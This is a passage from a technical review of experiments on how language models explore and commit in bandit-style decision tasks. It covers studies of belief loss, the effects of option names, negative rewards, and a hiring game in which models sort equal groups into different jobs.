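Suppose a false positive has a loss of 7, a false negative has a loss of 3, and the true probability of a positive case is 0.6. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for a positive label and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for a negative label, so the negative label is better. If a model estimates the probability as 0.8, the positive label looks better, and choosing it gives a belief loss of 1. If the model correctly estimates 0.6 but still chooses the positive label, the belief loss is 0 and the residual is 1. The residual can be negative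 when a model acts better than its stated estimate implies.

Sun and colleagues divided each regret by the largest regret possible for that pair of costs, then averaged over nine pairs. On this scale, a coin toss would score a little over 0.2. The table gives their results for cases with three and five features.

| Model | Reasoning | Belief loss, 3 features | Residual, 3 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Residual, 5 features |
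|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | high | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 estimated probabilities about as well as it did with reasoning, but its decisions matched its stated probabilities only 87 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent with medium reasoning. The match was about the same (88 per cent) when Sun and colleagues removed the table of cases and gave the model its own estimate, so much of the problem seems to be in weighing the costs. Reasoning made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it mainly improved the estimates in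 the five-feature cases.

Even the remaining belief loss may not be misreading. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not include this rule. A model that used only past cases identical to the new one would often have had about five cases, when 50 were relevant. Sun and colleagues recalculated the results using the frequency among identical cases as the right answer. With five features, total regret fell from 0.021 to about zero for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and from 0.022 to about 0.003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. Both models apparently read the table almost perfectly but relied on a small part of it.

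The model's decisions in this study don't affect what it sees later, so acting against its own estimate is always a mistake. In a bandit, doing so may be sensible exploration, so the optimisation residual can't be applied to a bandit unless only one round remains.

### Why one choice is hard to call greedy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn against relying on a similar, convenient test of exploration, which stops a game at round 30, asks for the next choice and checks whether the model picks the leading arm or a neglected one. They tried it with GPT-3.5 on their main five-armed problem, using 30-round histories generated by random choices, UCB or Thompson sampling. They gave 50 histories of each kind to the model and to the two algorithms.

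UCB chose the least-tried arm 46 per cent of the time after random histories, 26 per cent after Thompson sampling's histories and 9 per cent after its own. The rule was the same each time, but the least-tried arm had few tries for different reasons. After random choices, an arm has few tries only by chance, and UCB's formula often favours trying it again. In a history that UCB itself produced, the least-tried arm usually has few tries because it did badly, and UCB has already retried it as often as its formula requires. A researcher might therefore judge UCB to be exploratory or greedy depending on which histories they saw.

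The two labels also overlap. After random histories, UCB chose the leading arm 84 per cent of the time and the least-tried arm 46 per cent of the time. These add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of its choices must have fitted both labels. The overlap is expected because an arm with few tries is more likely to have an extreme average.

GPT-3.5's choices were easy to interpret only at the extremes. With a summarised history, it picked the leading arm 82 to 94 per cent of the time, which looks too greedy. With a raw history and a hint about exploration, it picked the leader only about 20 per cent of the time, which looks too even. With the basic prompt, Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged its choices to be within the reasonable range set by the two algorithms, yet the same prompt failed over whole runs. A tendency that is hard to see in one choice can still determine the outcome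 of a 100-round run. A fairer test of a single choice would compare it with the optimal choice for the same history and number of remaining rounds, which is practical for two arms.

### Scoring what a model gathers

Another approach lets the model gather its own evidence and then has a program read that evidence perfectly. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game for this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player has between two and 15 test presses, which earn nothing, and must then name the 90 per cent button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

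A player that chooses its tests and interprets the results optimally succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. The researchers took each model's test presses and calculated how often a player that interpreted the results perfectly would have named the right button. The gap between that rate and 67.8 per cent is the sampling loss, due to poor choices of what to test. Any further drop to the model's actual score is the inference loss, due to poor interpretation of the results.

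Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models were better at interpreting evidence than at choosing which evidence to collect, losing 2.9 points to inference and 5.1 to sampling. The 46 people who completed the study showed the opposite pattern, losing 5.8 points to inference and 1.5 to sampling.

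But the sampling loss in this game is not lock-in. The best policy is to keep testing the button that currently seems most likely to be special, because a single green result is strong evidence against it. The models did this less consistently than people did, and GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose its tests almost independently of what it had seen. Guiomar and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that how well a model interprets results can differ from how well it gathers them, but no evidence that models return to neglected options too rarely.

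Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found that language models explored too little. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of simulated experiments, for example to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction. With reasoning, they mostly picked candidates similar to those already in the prompt and avoided uncertain ones, even though they nearly always wrote about wanting to explore. Telling them to explore had no measurable effect. A statistical tool that estimated each candidate's value and uncertainty helped only partly.

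Akke and colleagues then removed the list of past results from the prompt but left the tool, which still had all the data. The models' choices became about as uncertain as those of Thompson sampling. Some of this change may have occurred simply because a model without the list depends more on the candidates the tool suggests. But the models' stated intentions to explore also matched their choices more closely without the list, which suggests that the list itself had been limiting their exploration. The wider search did not clearly improve results across the seven datasets.

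This complicates the distinction between reading and gathering, because a model might read a list accurately and still search less widely because of it. It also seems to conflict with GPT-4's behaviour on bandit problems, where GPT-4 played almost perfectly greedily when a summary replaced the raw list. The difference is probably that the tool supplied an explicit estimate of uncertainty, while GPT-4 had to work out the uncertainty from the summary's counts and averages.

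### Diagnosing a run that locks in

When a model locks onto the wrong arm, an experimenter can take the history as it stood in the round after the model last chose the best arm, then ask the model in a fresh conversation how many times each arm was tried and what its average reward was. This tests the model on the lopsided histories it faces in play, which the exploitation puzzles don't use. If the answers are wrong in a way that favours the chosen arm, misreading could explain the lock-in. If they are right, the model may still not have worked them out during play, so the experimenter should also run the game with the correct figures in every prompt.

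If a model still locks in when the prompt gives it the correct figures, the fault lies in how it gathers evidence. GPT-5 did this in Choi and colleagues' experiment with two peers, although the gap between the peers was small enough that settling on one is hard to call a mistake.

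## Do early outcomes count for more than later ones?

A model that can report every arm's record correctly may still give some outcomes more weight than others when it chooses. Scores from free play, such as regret and suffix failures, can't be used to detect this, so a researcher has to change the order of the outcomes or fit a formula for how the model learns.

### Changing only the order

Reordering an arm's successes and failures is a fair test of whether early outcomes count for more because, at a fixed success rate μ, every ordering of s successes and f failures has the same probability, μ^s × (1 − μ)^f.

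Suppose two prompts show the same sequence of choices and the same results for arm B. Arm A succeeds in four of eight tries in both, but its successes come first in one prompt and last in the other. If the model chooses A more often after one prompt than the other, a tendency to copy the most frequent option can't explain the difference.

The prompt has to say that the success rates never change, because a player has good reason to give recent outcomes more weight if the rates might change. The prompt in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* said only that the rates were "unknown at the start". Moving the successes to the beginning also moves the failures to the end, so a bias towards early outcomes and a bias towards the latest one could cancel out. A better test keeps the last few outcomes fixed and swaps the early ones with those in the middle.

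There seem to be very few, if any, published tests of this kind on language models playing bandits. The closest work reorders other kinds of material. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of words describing a person, running from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse, and found that the earlier words shaped their impression more. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) applied this design to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured the effect of position on Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions and found a consistent bias towards earlier items, but it was about five times as strong in one condition as in another. These results don't carry over directly to bandits. Unlike the order of random payouts, the order of a description can be informative, because people often mention what matters most first.

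One possible cause of such a bias is that most language models process text in one direction. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two other kinds of network to recall lists. A network that reads and writes one item at a time recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and usually began there. T5, which can look at the whole list at once, did not favor the start. These results are about recall, though, and a model could remember early items well without giving them extra weight in an average.

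Whether people give more weight to early or late evidence depends on the procedure. Experiments reviewed in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) mostly found that people gave more weight to the latest evidence when they revised their opinions step by step. A bandit game also requires a decision after every outcome, so a bias towards the latest outcome is at least as plausible as one towards the first.

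### What a fitted formula can show

Psychologists usually describe bandit play with two equations, one for learning and one for choosing. After a reward r, the player updates its estimate Q of the chosen arm:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

It then chooses among the arms with probabilities that depend on those estimates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, which appeared in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*, use this version:

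probability of choosing arm a ∝ exp(β × [Q(a) + φ × S(a) + ρ × L(a)])

S(a) is the player's uncertainty about arm a's average, and L(a) is 1 for the arm it chose last and 0 for the others. The uncertainty bonus φ measures directed exploration, and ρ is a bonus for repeating the last choice. A lower β makes choices more random.

A bias towards early outcomes should be modelled in the learning rate α. If α is 1/n on the nth try of an arm, the estimate Q is the plain average and every outcome counts equally. A constant α favours later outcomes, because each update shrinks the weight of all earlier ones. For early outcomes to count for more, α has to fall faster than 1/n. With α = 1/n², for example, the first of three outcomes gets 67 per cent of the weight, the second 22 per cent and the third 11 per cent.

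Some learning rules use one learning rate for rewards above the current estimate and another for rewards below it. The table shows the estimate that each of four rules would give for arm A after its four successes and four failures, starting from 0.5.

| Learning rate | Estimate if successes came first | Estimate if successes came last |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n (plain average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/n² | 0.90 | 0.10 |
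| Constant 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.87 after good outcomes, 0.10 after bad ones | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Only the 1/n² rule favours early outcomes. The formula in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* uses a constant learning rate, so it could not have detected this bias. Fitting it to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.33, and nearly the highest β the fit allowed. The paper concludes that early preferences persist because new evidence has little influence. But the formula also produces ordinary greedy lock-in, because it starts both arms at 0 and an arm with a single success then stays ahead of an untried arm forever.

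The formula also fails to capture how rarely the models switched arms. When both arms gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, the estimate for a model's usual arm would stay near 0.25. Even if the estimate for the other arm were still 0, the formula with β at its maximum of 5 would predict the usual arm in only about 78 per cent of rounds. In the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of failures. A bonus for repeating a choice could account for the difference, but the formula doesn't include one.

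### Good outcomes and the model's own choices

The last row of the table uses learning rates estimated for Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024). The model played 50 runs of 96 choices between pairs of slot machines. Its estimates moved 87 per cent of the way towards a better-than-expected reward but 10 per cent of the way towards a worse-than-expected one. People in an earlier experiment with the same design showed a similar but weaker asymmetry.

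A player with these rates would value an arm that succeeds 40 per cent of the time at about 0.85 on average. It could easily stay with a bad arm for a long time, but a success in round 20 would affect it as much as one in round 1. The player gives extra weight to good outcomes, but a test that swaps the order of outcomes would make this look like a preference for recent ones.

The model learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones on the machine it chose. When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad outcomes than from its good ones. In both cases, it learned more from evidence that supported its choice. This asymmetry disappeared when the model had not made the choices itself.

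A model that favors options it has already chosen could stay with one that did well early, even if it gives early outcomes no special weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar tendency outside bandits, with models keeping their first answer to a question when they received contrary advice. An experiment that swaps the order of outcomes should therefore present each history twice, once as the model's own choices and once as someone else's.

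Schubert and colleagues' formulas also lack a repetition bonus, a term for the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome. A player with this tendency will seem to ignore failures, so fitting the formulas to its choices may produce a low learning rate for bad outcomes.

### People and models on the same bandits

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people on two standard tasks. The first has two arms and lasts ten rounds. Each arm's average reward is drawn at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual rewards vary around it by about 3 points. The second has four arms whose averages drift over 300 rounds. The human data came from earlier experiments with 45 people on the first task and 31 on the second. Each model played 300 two-armed games and 15 four-armed ones.

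Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without a prompt to think out loud. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they varied the amount of built-in reasoning instead. The table shows some of the results, and the paper's online appendix gives them in full.

| Player | φ, two arms | Regret, two arms | φ, four arms | Regret, four arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.1 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 1,509 |
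| GPT-4o-mini | −0.3 | 13.5 | −8.0 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.1 | 12.7 | −10.5 | 2,473 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 1.2 | 11.9 | −6.6 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 2.6 | 14.1 | −4.2 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 | 11.0 | −6.1 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1.7 | 15.7 | −2.8 | 1,504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.4 | 19.7 | −4.2 | 2,551 |
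| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning | 1.1 | 15.7 | −2.9 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 | 10.9 | −4.4 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 2.6 | 16.6 | −3.5 | 1,678 |
| UCB | 1.4 | 14.7 | −10.0 | 2,308 |

On the two-armed task, reasoning increased the uncertainty bonus in all five pairs, often to the human level or beyond, but regret also rose in three of them. The arms' average rewards typically differ by about 11 points, so trying each arm once ranks them correctly about 90 per cent of the time. With only ten rounds, further exploration mostly loses points. In a later 300-round version of the task, models with more reasoning had regret close to UCB's.

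Reasoning lowered regret in every pair on the four-armed task. Both Gemini models scored about the same as people, although 15 runs are too few to rank players whose scores are this close. The uncertainty bonus was still negative for every model. Unlike people, the models rarely went back to check arms they hadn't tried for a while.

The models chose the arm with the best record most often around round 50, and their rate then fluctuated, while the human rate stayed fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues interpret the peak as early over-commitment by players that assume the rewards are fixed. UCB, which does assume fixed rewards, had a similar peak. The models were told in the prompt only that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time", so they may not have taken into account that an old result could be out of date.

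When rewards drift, recent outcomes should count for more than old ones, and a player that treats the rewards as fixed gives old outcomes too much weight. Zhang and colleagues' fit can't measure this error because it assumes that every player knows the true rate of drift. On the two-armed task, it assumes that every player weighs all outcomes equally. If a model did favour early outcomes, the effect would appear in the fit as something else, such as a repetition bonus or a low bonus for uncertainty.

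Results for simple algorithms show that the fitted numbers can be misleading. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, yet its fitted φ on the four-armed task was −10. The purely greedy rule has no bonus for uncertainty or repetition, but in simulated 300-round games with two arms, its fitted uncertainty bonus was 3.3 and its fitted repetition bonus was 12.5 points.

GPT-4o-mini's four-armed results have a similar problem. The arm a player keeps choosing is also the one it is least uncertain about, so avoiding uncertainty and repeating out of habit look nearly the same. Without the uncertainty term, the formula typically gave the model's next choice a probability of about 36 per cent. Adding the term raised this to 94 per cent, and then adding the repetition bonus changed almost nothing. The regret figures don't depend on the formula, so they are stronger evidence that some models did worse than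 people.

Models sometimes do better than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models scored higher on three other standard tests, including the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from experience which of four card decks pay best.

A player can also repeat an early success without misjudging any evidence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players chose which of six potions to brew and then tried to find its recipe. A correct recipe always worked, so there was no noise to misread. Over 144 free choices, the 175 people gradually learned a range of recipes. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept using one recipe they had found or performed poorly.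 Nobody had told the players that a test on all the recipes would follow, so repeating a known success was a reasonable way to keep succeeding. The result is evidence of narrow exploration but provides little evidence about how the models weigh early outcomes.

### Overreacting to new evidence

In some experiments, models react strongly to the latest outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash 100 choices between two options and showed them both payoffs after every round, so the models had no need to explore. Averaged over four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option had the higher payoff in the last round matched 78 to 91 per cent of the models' choices, depending on the model and how the history was presented, compared with 67 per cent of the choices made by 110 people.

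After a rare large loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round, then behaved almost as if the loss had never happened. These are small models from 2024, but their behaviour is the opposite of giving early outcomes extra weight. In a bandit task, this behaviour would lead to frequent switching and make lock-in unlikely.

Akke and colleagues tested five newer models on simulated biochemical experiments and also found overreaction. They had a separate language model read the five models' reasoning and estimate the probability each model assigned to each ingredient belonging to the best candidate. They then checked whether these probabilities changed in a predictable direction.

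A rational learner's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. If it expected its confidence in an ingredient to rise after the next batch, it should already have raised it. When high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, earlier evidence may have moved them too far. Measurement error can create the same pattern, because a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this error and still found overreaction in all five models. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

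Yet the same models kept choosing candidates close to those already in the prompt, a tendency that Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the models' inferences rather than their choice of the next candidate.

The same combination can produce lock-in on a bandit. A player that judges arms by their plain averages values an arm at 1 after one success in one try, while a learner that initially considered all success rates equally likely would estimate 2/3. The player has overreacted to new evidence, although its rule will give the fiftieth outcome as much weight as the first. If it then keeps choosing that arm, it gets no new evidence about the others and seems to be holding on to an early success.

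This account works only if the player reacts less strongly to outcomes after the first few. If it kept reacting as strongly as the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, it would switch arms after a failure or two. Akke and colleagues found that later updates were better calibrated than the first, which fits the account. But their models chose among hundreds or thousands of candidates and had useful prior knowledge about many of them.

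Context-stickiness may also explain a result from an earlier study by Gupta and colleagues (2025). They shuffled the outcomes in a model's list of past experiments, so that good results appeared next to the wrong candidates, and the model did no worse. They concluded that models ignore experimental feedback. Akke and colleagues point out that the shuffled list still contains the same candidates, so a model that searches close to the candidates in its prompt might search in much the same places either way.

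## How the names of the options change exploration

A language model can favour an arm before it has seen any outcome. UCB and Thompson sampling use only the arms' past rewards, so renaming the arms does not affect them. A language model also receives the names as input, and may favour an arm called "Phenomenal" regardless of its rewards. If the model then stays with that arm, its choices can look like commitment to an early success.

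Austin, Suleman and Cheung tested this in *Semantic Bandits* by changing the names of the arms and leaving the rewards alone.

### Three arms and four kinds of name

Each game had three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and lasted ten rounds. In the main results an arm paid exactly its average every time. Versions with random noise gave similar results. The names came from four sets:

- Rank names stated the order: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
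- World-knowledge names described fields, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", or clothes that did or didn't suit the weather.
- Sentiment names were adjectives, such as "Phenomenal", "Typical" and "Repulsive".
- Neutral names were random strings of six characters, such as f4tjo5.

In the helpful version, the best arm had the most attractive name. The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst arms. The prompt presented the game as an abstract bandit problem, a farmer's choice of field, or a website's choice of clothes to recommend. Three models played ten runs in each condition, with the order of the arms shuffled between runs. The prompt gave the number of tries and the average reward for each arm, so the models did not have to count.

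Austin and colleagues counted how many different arms a model tried and calculated its normalised regret, which is 0 for always choosing the best arm and 1 for always choosing the worst. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best gives a regret of 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, or 0.15 when normalised. UCB also scored 0.15, so it never went back to a worse arm. The main results therefore test whether a model tries all the arms, and provide little evidence about how it handles noisy outcomes.

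The table shows normalised regret, with the average number of arms tried in brackets.

| Model | Scenario and names | Helpful | Misleading | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Abstract, rank | 0.00 (1.0) | 0.79 (1.7) | 0.16 (3.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | Clothes, world knowledge | 0.04 (1.7) | 0.86 (1.4) | 0.16 (3.0) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Abstract, rank | 0.04 (1.6) | 0.79 (1.5) | 0.29 (2.5) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Clothes, world knowledge | 0.07 (1.2) | 0.91 (1.2) | 0.47 (1.2) |
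| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Abstract, rank | 0.13 (2.8) | 0.27 (2.9) | 0.15 (3.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Clothes, world knowledge | 0.07 (2.1) | 0.56 (2.2) | 0.15 (3.0) |

With helpful rank names in the abstract problem, Qwen3-32B chose "Highest Reward" in all 100 rounds of its ten runs. With misleading names, its regret over the first three rounds averaged 147.5 out of 150, so 29 of the 30 choices in those rounds went to the arm called "Highest Reward", which was now the worst. With neutral names it tried every arm and did about as well as UCB, so the rank names were what stopped it from exploring.

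OLMo had the same regret of 0.79 with misleading rank names, but it also explored little when the names gave no hint. When it recommended clothes with neutral names, it tried only 1.2 arms on average and had a regret of 0.47. A player that picked an arm at random and never switched would have an expected regret of 0.5. Meaningful names mostly determined which arm OLMo got stuck on. OLMo explored more when the prompt called the task a bandit problem. This fits a suggestion by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that a prompt's wording can cue a model's knowledge of bandit algorithms.

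Adding the regret under helpful names to the regret under misleading names gives a rough test of whether the rewards affected a player's choices at all. If a player chooses by name and ignores the rewards, swapping the names turns a regret of x into 1 − x, so the two add up to 1. For a player that tries each arm once and keeps the best, they add up to 0.30. OLMo's total was 0.98 for clothes with world-knowledge names and 1.00 for clothes with sentiment names (0.10 and 0.90). Qwen3's total for sentiment names in the abstract problem was 0.38, so it did respond to the rewards there.

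Gemini tried nearly all the arms in most conditions and lost much less than Qwen3 and OLMo, but it could reason at any length, while they were limited to 150 tokens (roughly 100 words). Gemini did worse on a larger problem. In the abstract problem with five arms and misleading rank names, its regret was 0.60 and it tried an average of 2.67 arms. This result must come from even fewer than ten runs, because ten runs can't produce an average of 2.67.

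### When trusting a name is reasonable

Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven choice. This seems too strict for the rank names. "Highest Reward" is a statement about the rewards, and a reward of 25 does not contradict it until another arm gives a higher one. Qwen3 and OLMo often tried no other arm, so they had no evidence that the name was false.

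Outside such experiments, names are usually informative. In *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025), a model had to learn which software tool to use for a query, and it learned much less when the prompt identified the tools by index number instead of name. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues also found that models learned more slowly without meaningful labels.

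How long a learner should trust a name depends on how sure it was at the start. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) describes a learner that gives probability 1 − ε to one wrong arm and divides ε equally among the others. With K arms, the log-odds in favour of the wrong arm over any particular alternative are:

log-odds = ln[(1 − ε) × (K − 1) / ε]

In the five-armed problem from earlier, the best arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. A learner that knows these rates might begin 80 per cent sure, because of an arm's name, that it is the best. The log-odds of that arm over any one of the others are then ln 16, or about 2.77. Each failure of the named arm lowers them by ln 1.5, about 0.41, and each success raises them by the same amount. The arm therefore needs seven more failures than successes before another arm looks better.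 If its success rate is 0.4, that takes 35 rounds on average. A learner that updates perfectly but chooses for immediate reward would therefore choose the wrong arm for about a third of a 100-round run because of its name.

A model is more clearly in error when it keeps relying on the names after the outcomes have contradicted them. Austin and colleagues give an example in which Gemini was recommending shirts to a user in a cold climate. The warmer flannel shirt had earned a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50. The model still rejected the tank top, which would have earned 75, as "objectively the worst choice". It then went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that the shirt's true average might be higher than the reward observed so far. This is a single illustrative run, but it shows a model using its prior belief to decide both what to avoid and what to retry.

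A warning in the prompt that names might be misleading sometimes reduced regret. For Qwen3 with misleading rank names in the abstract problem, the warning cut regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and adding "Make sure to explore" cut it further to about 0.25. With helpful names, the warning raised regret from 0.00 to about 0.07, and adding the instruction to explore raised it to about 0.17. The warning alone also raised Qwen3's regret on the farm with misleading field names, from 0.28 to 0.45, and in the abstract problem with neutral names, from 0.16 to about 0.24. Each condition had ten runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

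### Negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also ran the games with 100 subtracted from each average reward, making them −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stayed the same, and trying each arm once before settling on the best still gave a regret of 0.15, but the models explored much more. With neutral field names, OLMo went from trying 1.4 arms to 2.8, and its regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14. With misleading rank names in the abstract problem, Qwen3 went from 1.7 arms to all three, and its regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17. With helpful names, the extra exploration raised Qwen3's regret from 0.00 to 0.15.

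To separate the effects of a reward's sign and size, the researchers fixed the model's first choice to the arm with the favoured name. They varied that arm's reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded whether the model switched arms in the next round. Qwen3 and OLMo switched far more often when the reward was negative, but Gemini did so only for clothes with world-knowledge names. The size of the reward had no clear effect.

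Austin and colleagues suggest that models evaluate a reward against a scale learned from their training data. A model may treat −25 as evidence of a bad choice because of the minus sign, whereas a bandit algorithm can simply compare it with the rewards from the other arms.

A simpler rule could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a player uses the greedy rule but values every untried arm at 0. If the first arm gives 25, the player never tries another. If the first arm gives −25, the player tries the other two before settling on one. With neutral names, this player's expected regret is 0.5 when rewards are positive and 0.15 when they are negative, close to OLMo's 0.47 and 0.14 on the farm. Qwen3 doesn't fit this rule, because it tried all three neutral arms even when rewards were positive. The prompt could also encourage the rule. Its template includes an observed average for every arm,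 and if that average is shown as 0 for untried arms, even a model with no expectations about the reward scale would have a reason to leave an arm that gave −25.

A model may switch more after a loss because it expects a higher reward from the other arm, not because it is seeking information. An experimenter could test this by giving the model a negative reward with only one round left, when information has no further use. If the model switches as often as it does with many rounds left, it is probably just switching for the higher expected reward. More exploration also doesn't guarantee better learning. Monea and colleagues found that models improved reliably only when the prompt left out past attempts with negative rewards.

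People show a similar but smaller effect. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, analysed 198 people's repeated choices between a safe and a risky option. About 63 per cent switched more often in problems with only losses than in problems with only gains, while 35 per cent did the reverse. The difference was largest early on and had reversed by round 62. Whether the payoffs were gains or losses explained switching somewhat better than their average size did. Danwitz, in *Exploration in Domains with Gains or Losses*, reports that people's exploration also depended on whether a game paid more or less than they expected from earlier games.

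Many experiments use only rewards of 1 and 0, so the model never receives a negative reward. This may account for part of the lock-in found in those experiments. Repeating a study with rewards of 0 and −1 would be an easy test, since subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which arm is best or by how much.

### Separating a favourite name from a first success

Suppose a model always chooses the same name first and never switches. If each name stays on the same arm in every run, the model will have a suffix failure either in every run or in none. If the experimenter shuffles the names among five arms, it will fail in 80 per cent of runs. The failure rate alone could not distinguish this preference for a name from overreaction to a first outcome.

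Neutral names reduce this problem. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, gave the options randomly assigned names such as "slot machine G". But even single letters are not fully neutral. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that small models favoured answers labelled "A", perhaps because so many English sentences begin with that word. When one of the labels was "I", they favoured "I". Using letters that are about equally common in English weakened the preference for particular labels, but the models then relied more on the order of the answers.

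Position preferences also vary. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models tended to pick the first of four answers, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to pick the last. With five answers, GPT-3.5 tended to pick later ones. A correction that works for one model or number of options may therefore fail for another, so experimenters have to shuffle names and positions independently.

Renaming may also fail to hide a familiar task. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a model had to work out the rules of small simulated worlds from records of play. After the researchers replaced the meaningful names, the model still named MiniGrid, a well-known collection of such worlds, in 48 of 50 runs.

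Shuffling names between runs stops a preference for one name from consistently helping or hurting the same arm, but the preference still affects each run. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, which has four lettered decks, and rotated the two good decks through all six possible pairs of letters. A model that always chose deck A first would therefore start on a good deck in half the runs and a bad one in the rest.

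The most direct control is to measure the model's first choice, before it has received any feedback. This takes one query instead of the 100 in a full run, so an experimenter can repeat it hundreds of times with different names and positions. The hiring game also includes a check for prior associations.

Once the experimenter knows which arm name the model prefers, they can make the first choice for it, sometimes picking that arm and sometimes another, and decide at random whether the choice succeeds. If the model returns to its preferred arm after either outcome, it is choosing by name. If it stays with whichever arm succeeded first, the outcome is affecting its choice, although an ordinary greedy rule would do the same.

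A related control changes only the recorded rewards, much as Gupta and colleagues did when they shuffled the outcomes of past experiments. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) used it on models that attempted a task repeatedly, with their earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. The models improved about as much when the researchers reversed the scores, randomised them or left them out. Those tasks were not bandits, but the same test would work on one. If a model keeps choosing the same arm after the experimenter turns that arm's early successes into failures, those successes were not the reason for its choice.

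## The hiring game: sorting equal groups into different jobs

In most of the experiments so far, one arm was better than the rest, so a model that settled on another arm lost reward. One of the most widely reported findings about early commitment comes from a game in which every arm is equally good. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend people from four invented groups for a series of jobs. The groups were equally good at every job, but the models soon reserved different kinds of work for different groups. Wu and colleagues call this a new social bias and attribute it to too little exploration.

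### Toma City

The prompt casts the model as a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model fills 40 positions, one per round. Each time, it is given a job opening drawn at random from 20 jobs and four applicants, one from each village, with no other information about them. It picks one and is then told whether the hire earned a point. Every hire succeeds with probability 0.9, regardless of job or village. The standard sample was 30 runs per condition.

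The 20 jobs form four classes, based on a psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence. People associate doctors and teachers with both qualities, lawyers and bankers with competence only, childcare aides and waiters with warmth only, and janitors and cashiers with neither. The prompt lists the jobs in four rows, one for each class, without naming the classes. Each class has about ten openings in a run. A learner that treats the classes separately therefore faces four small bandit problems at once, with the villages as arms.

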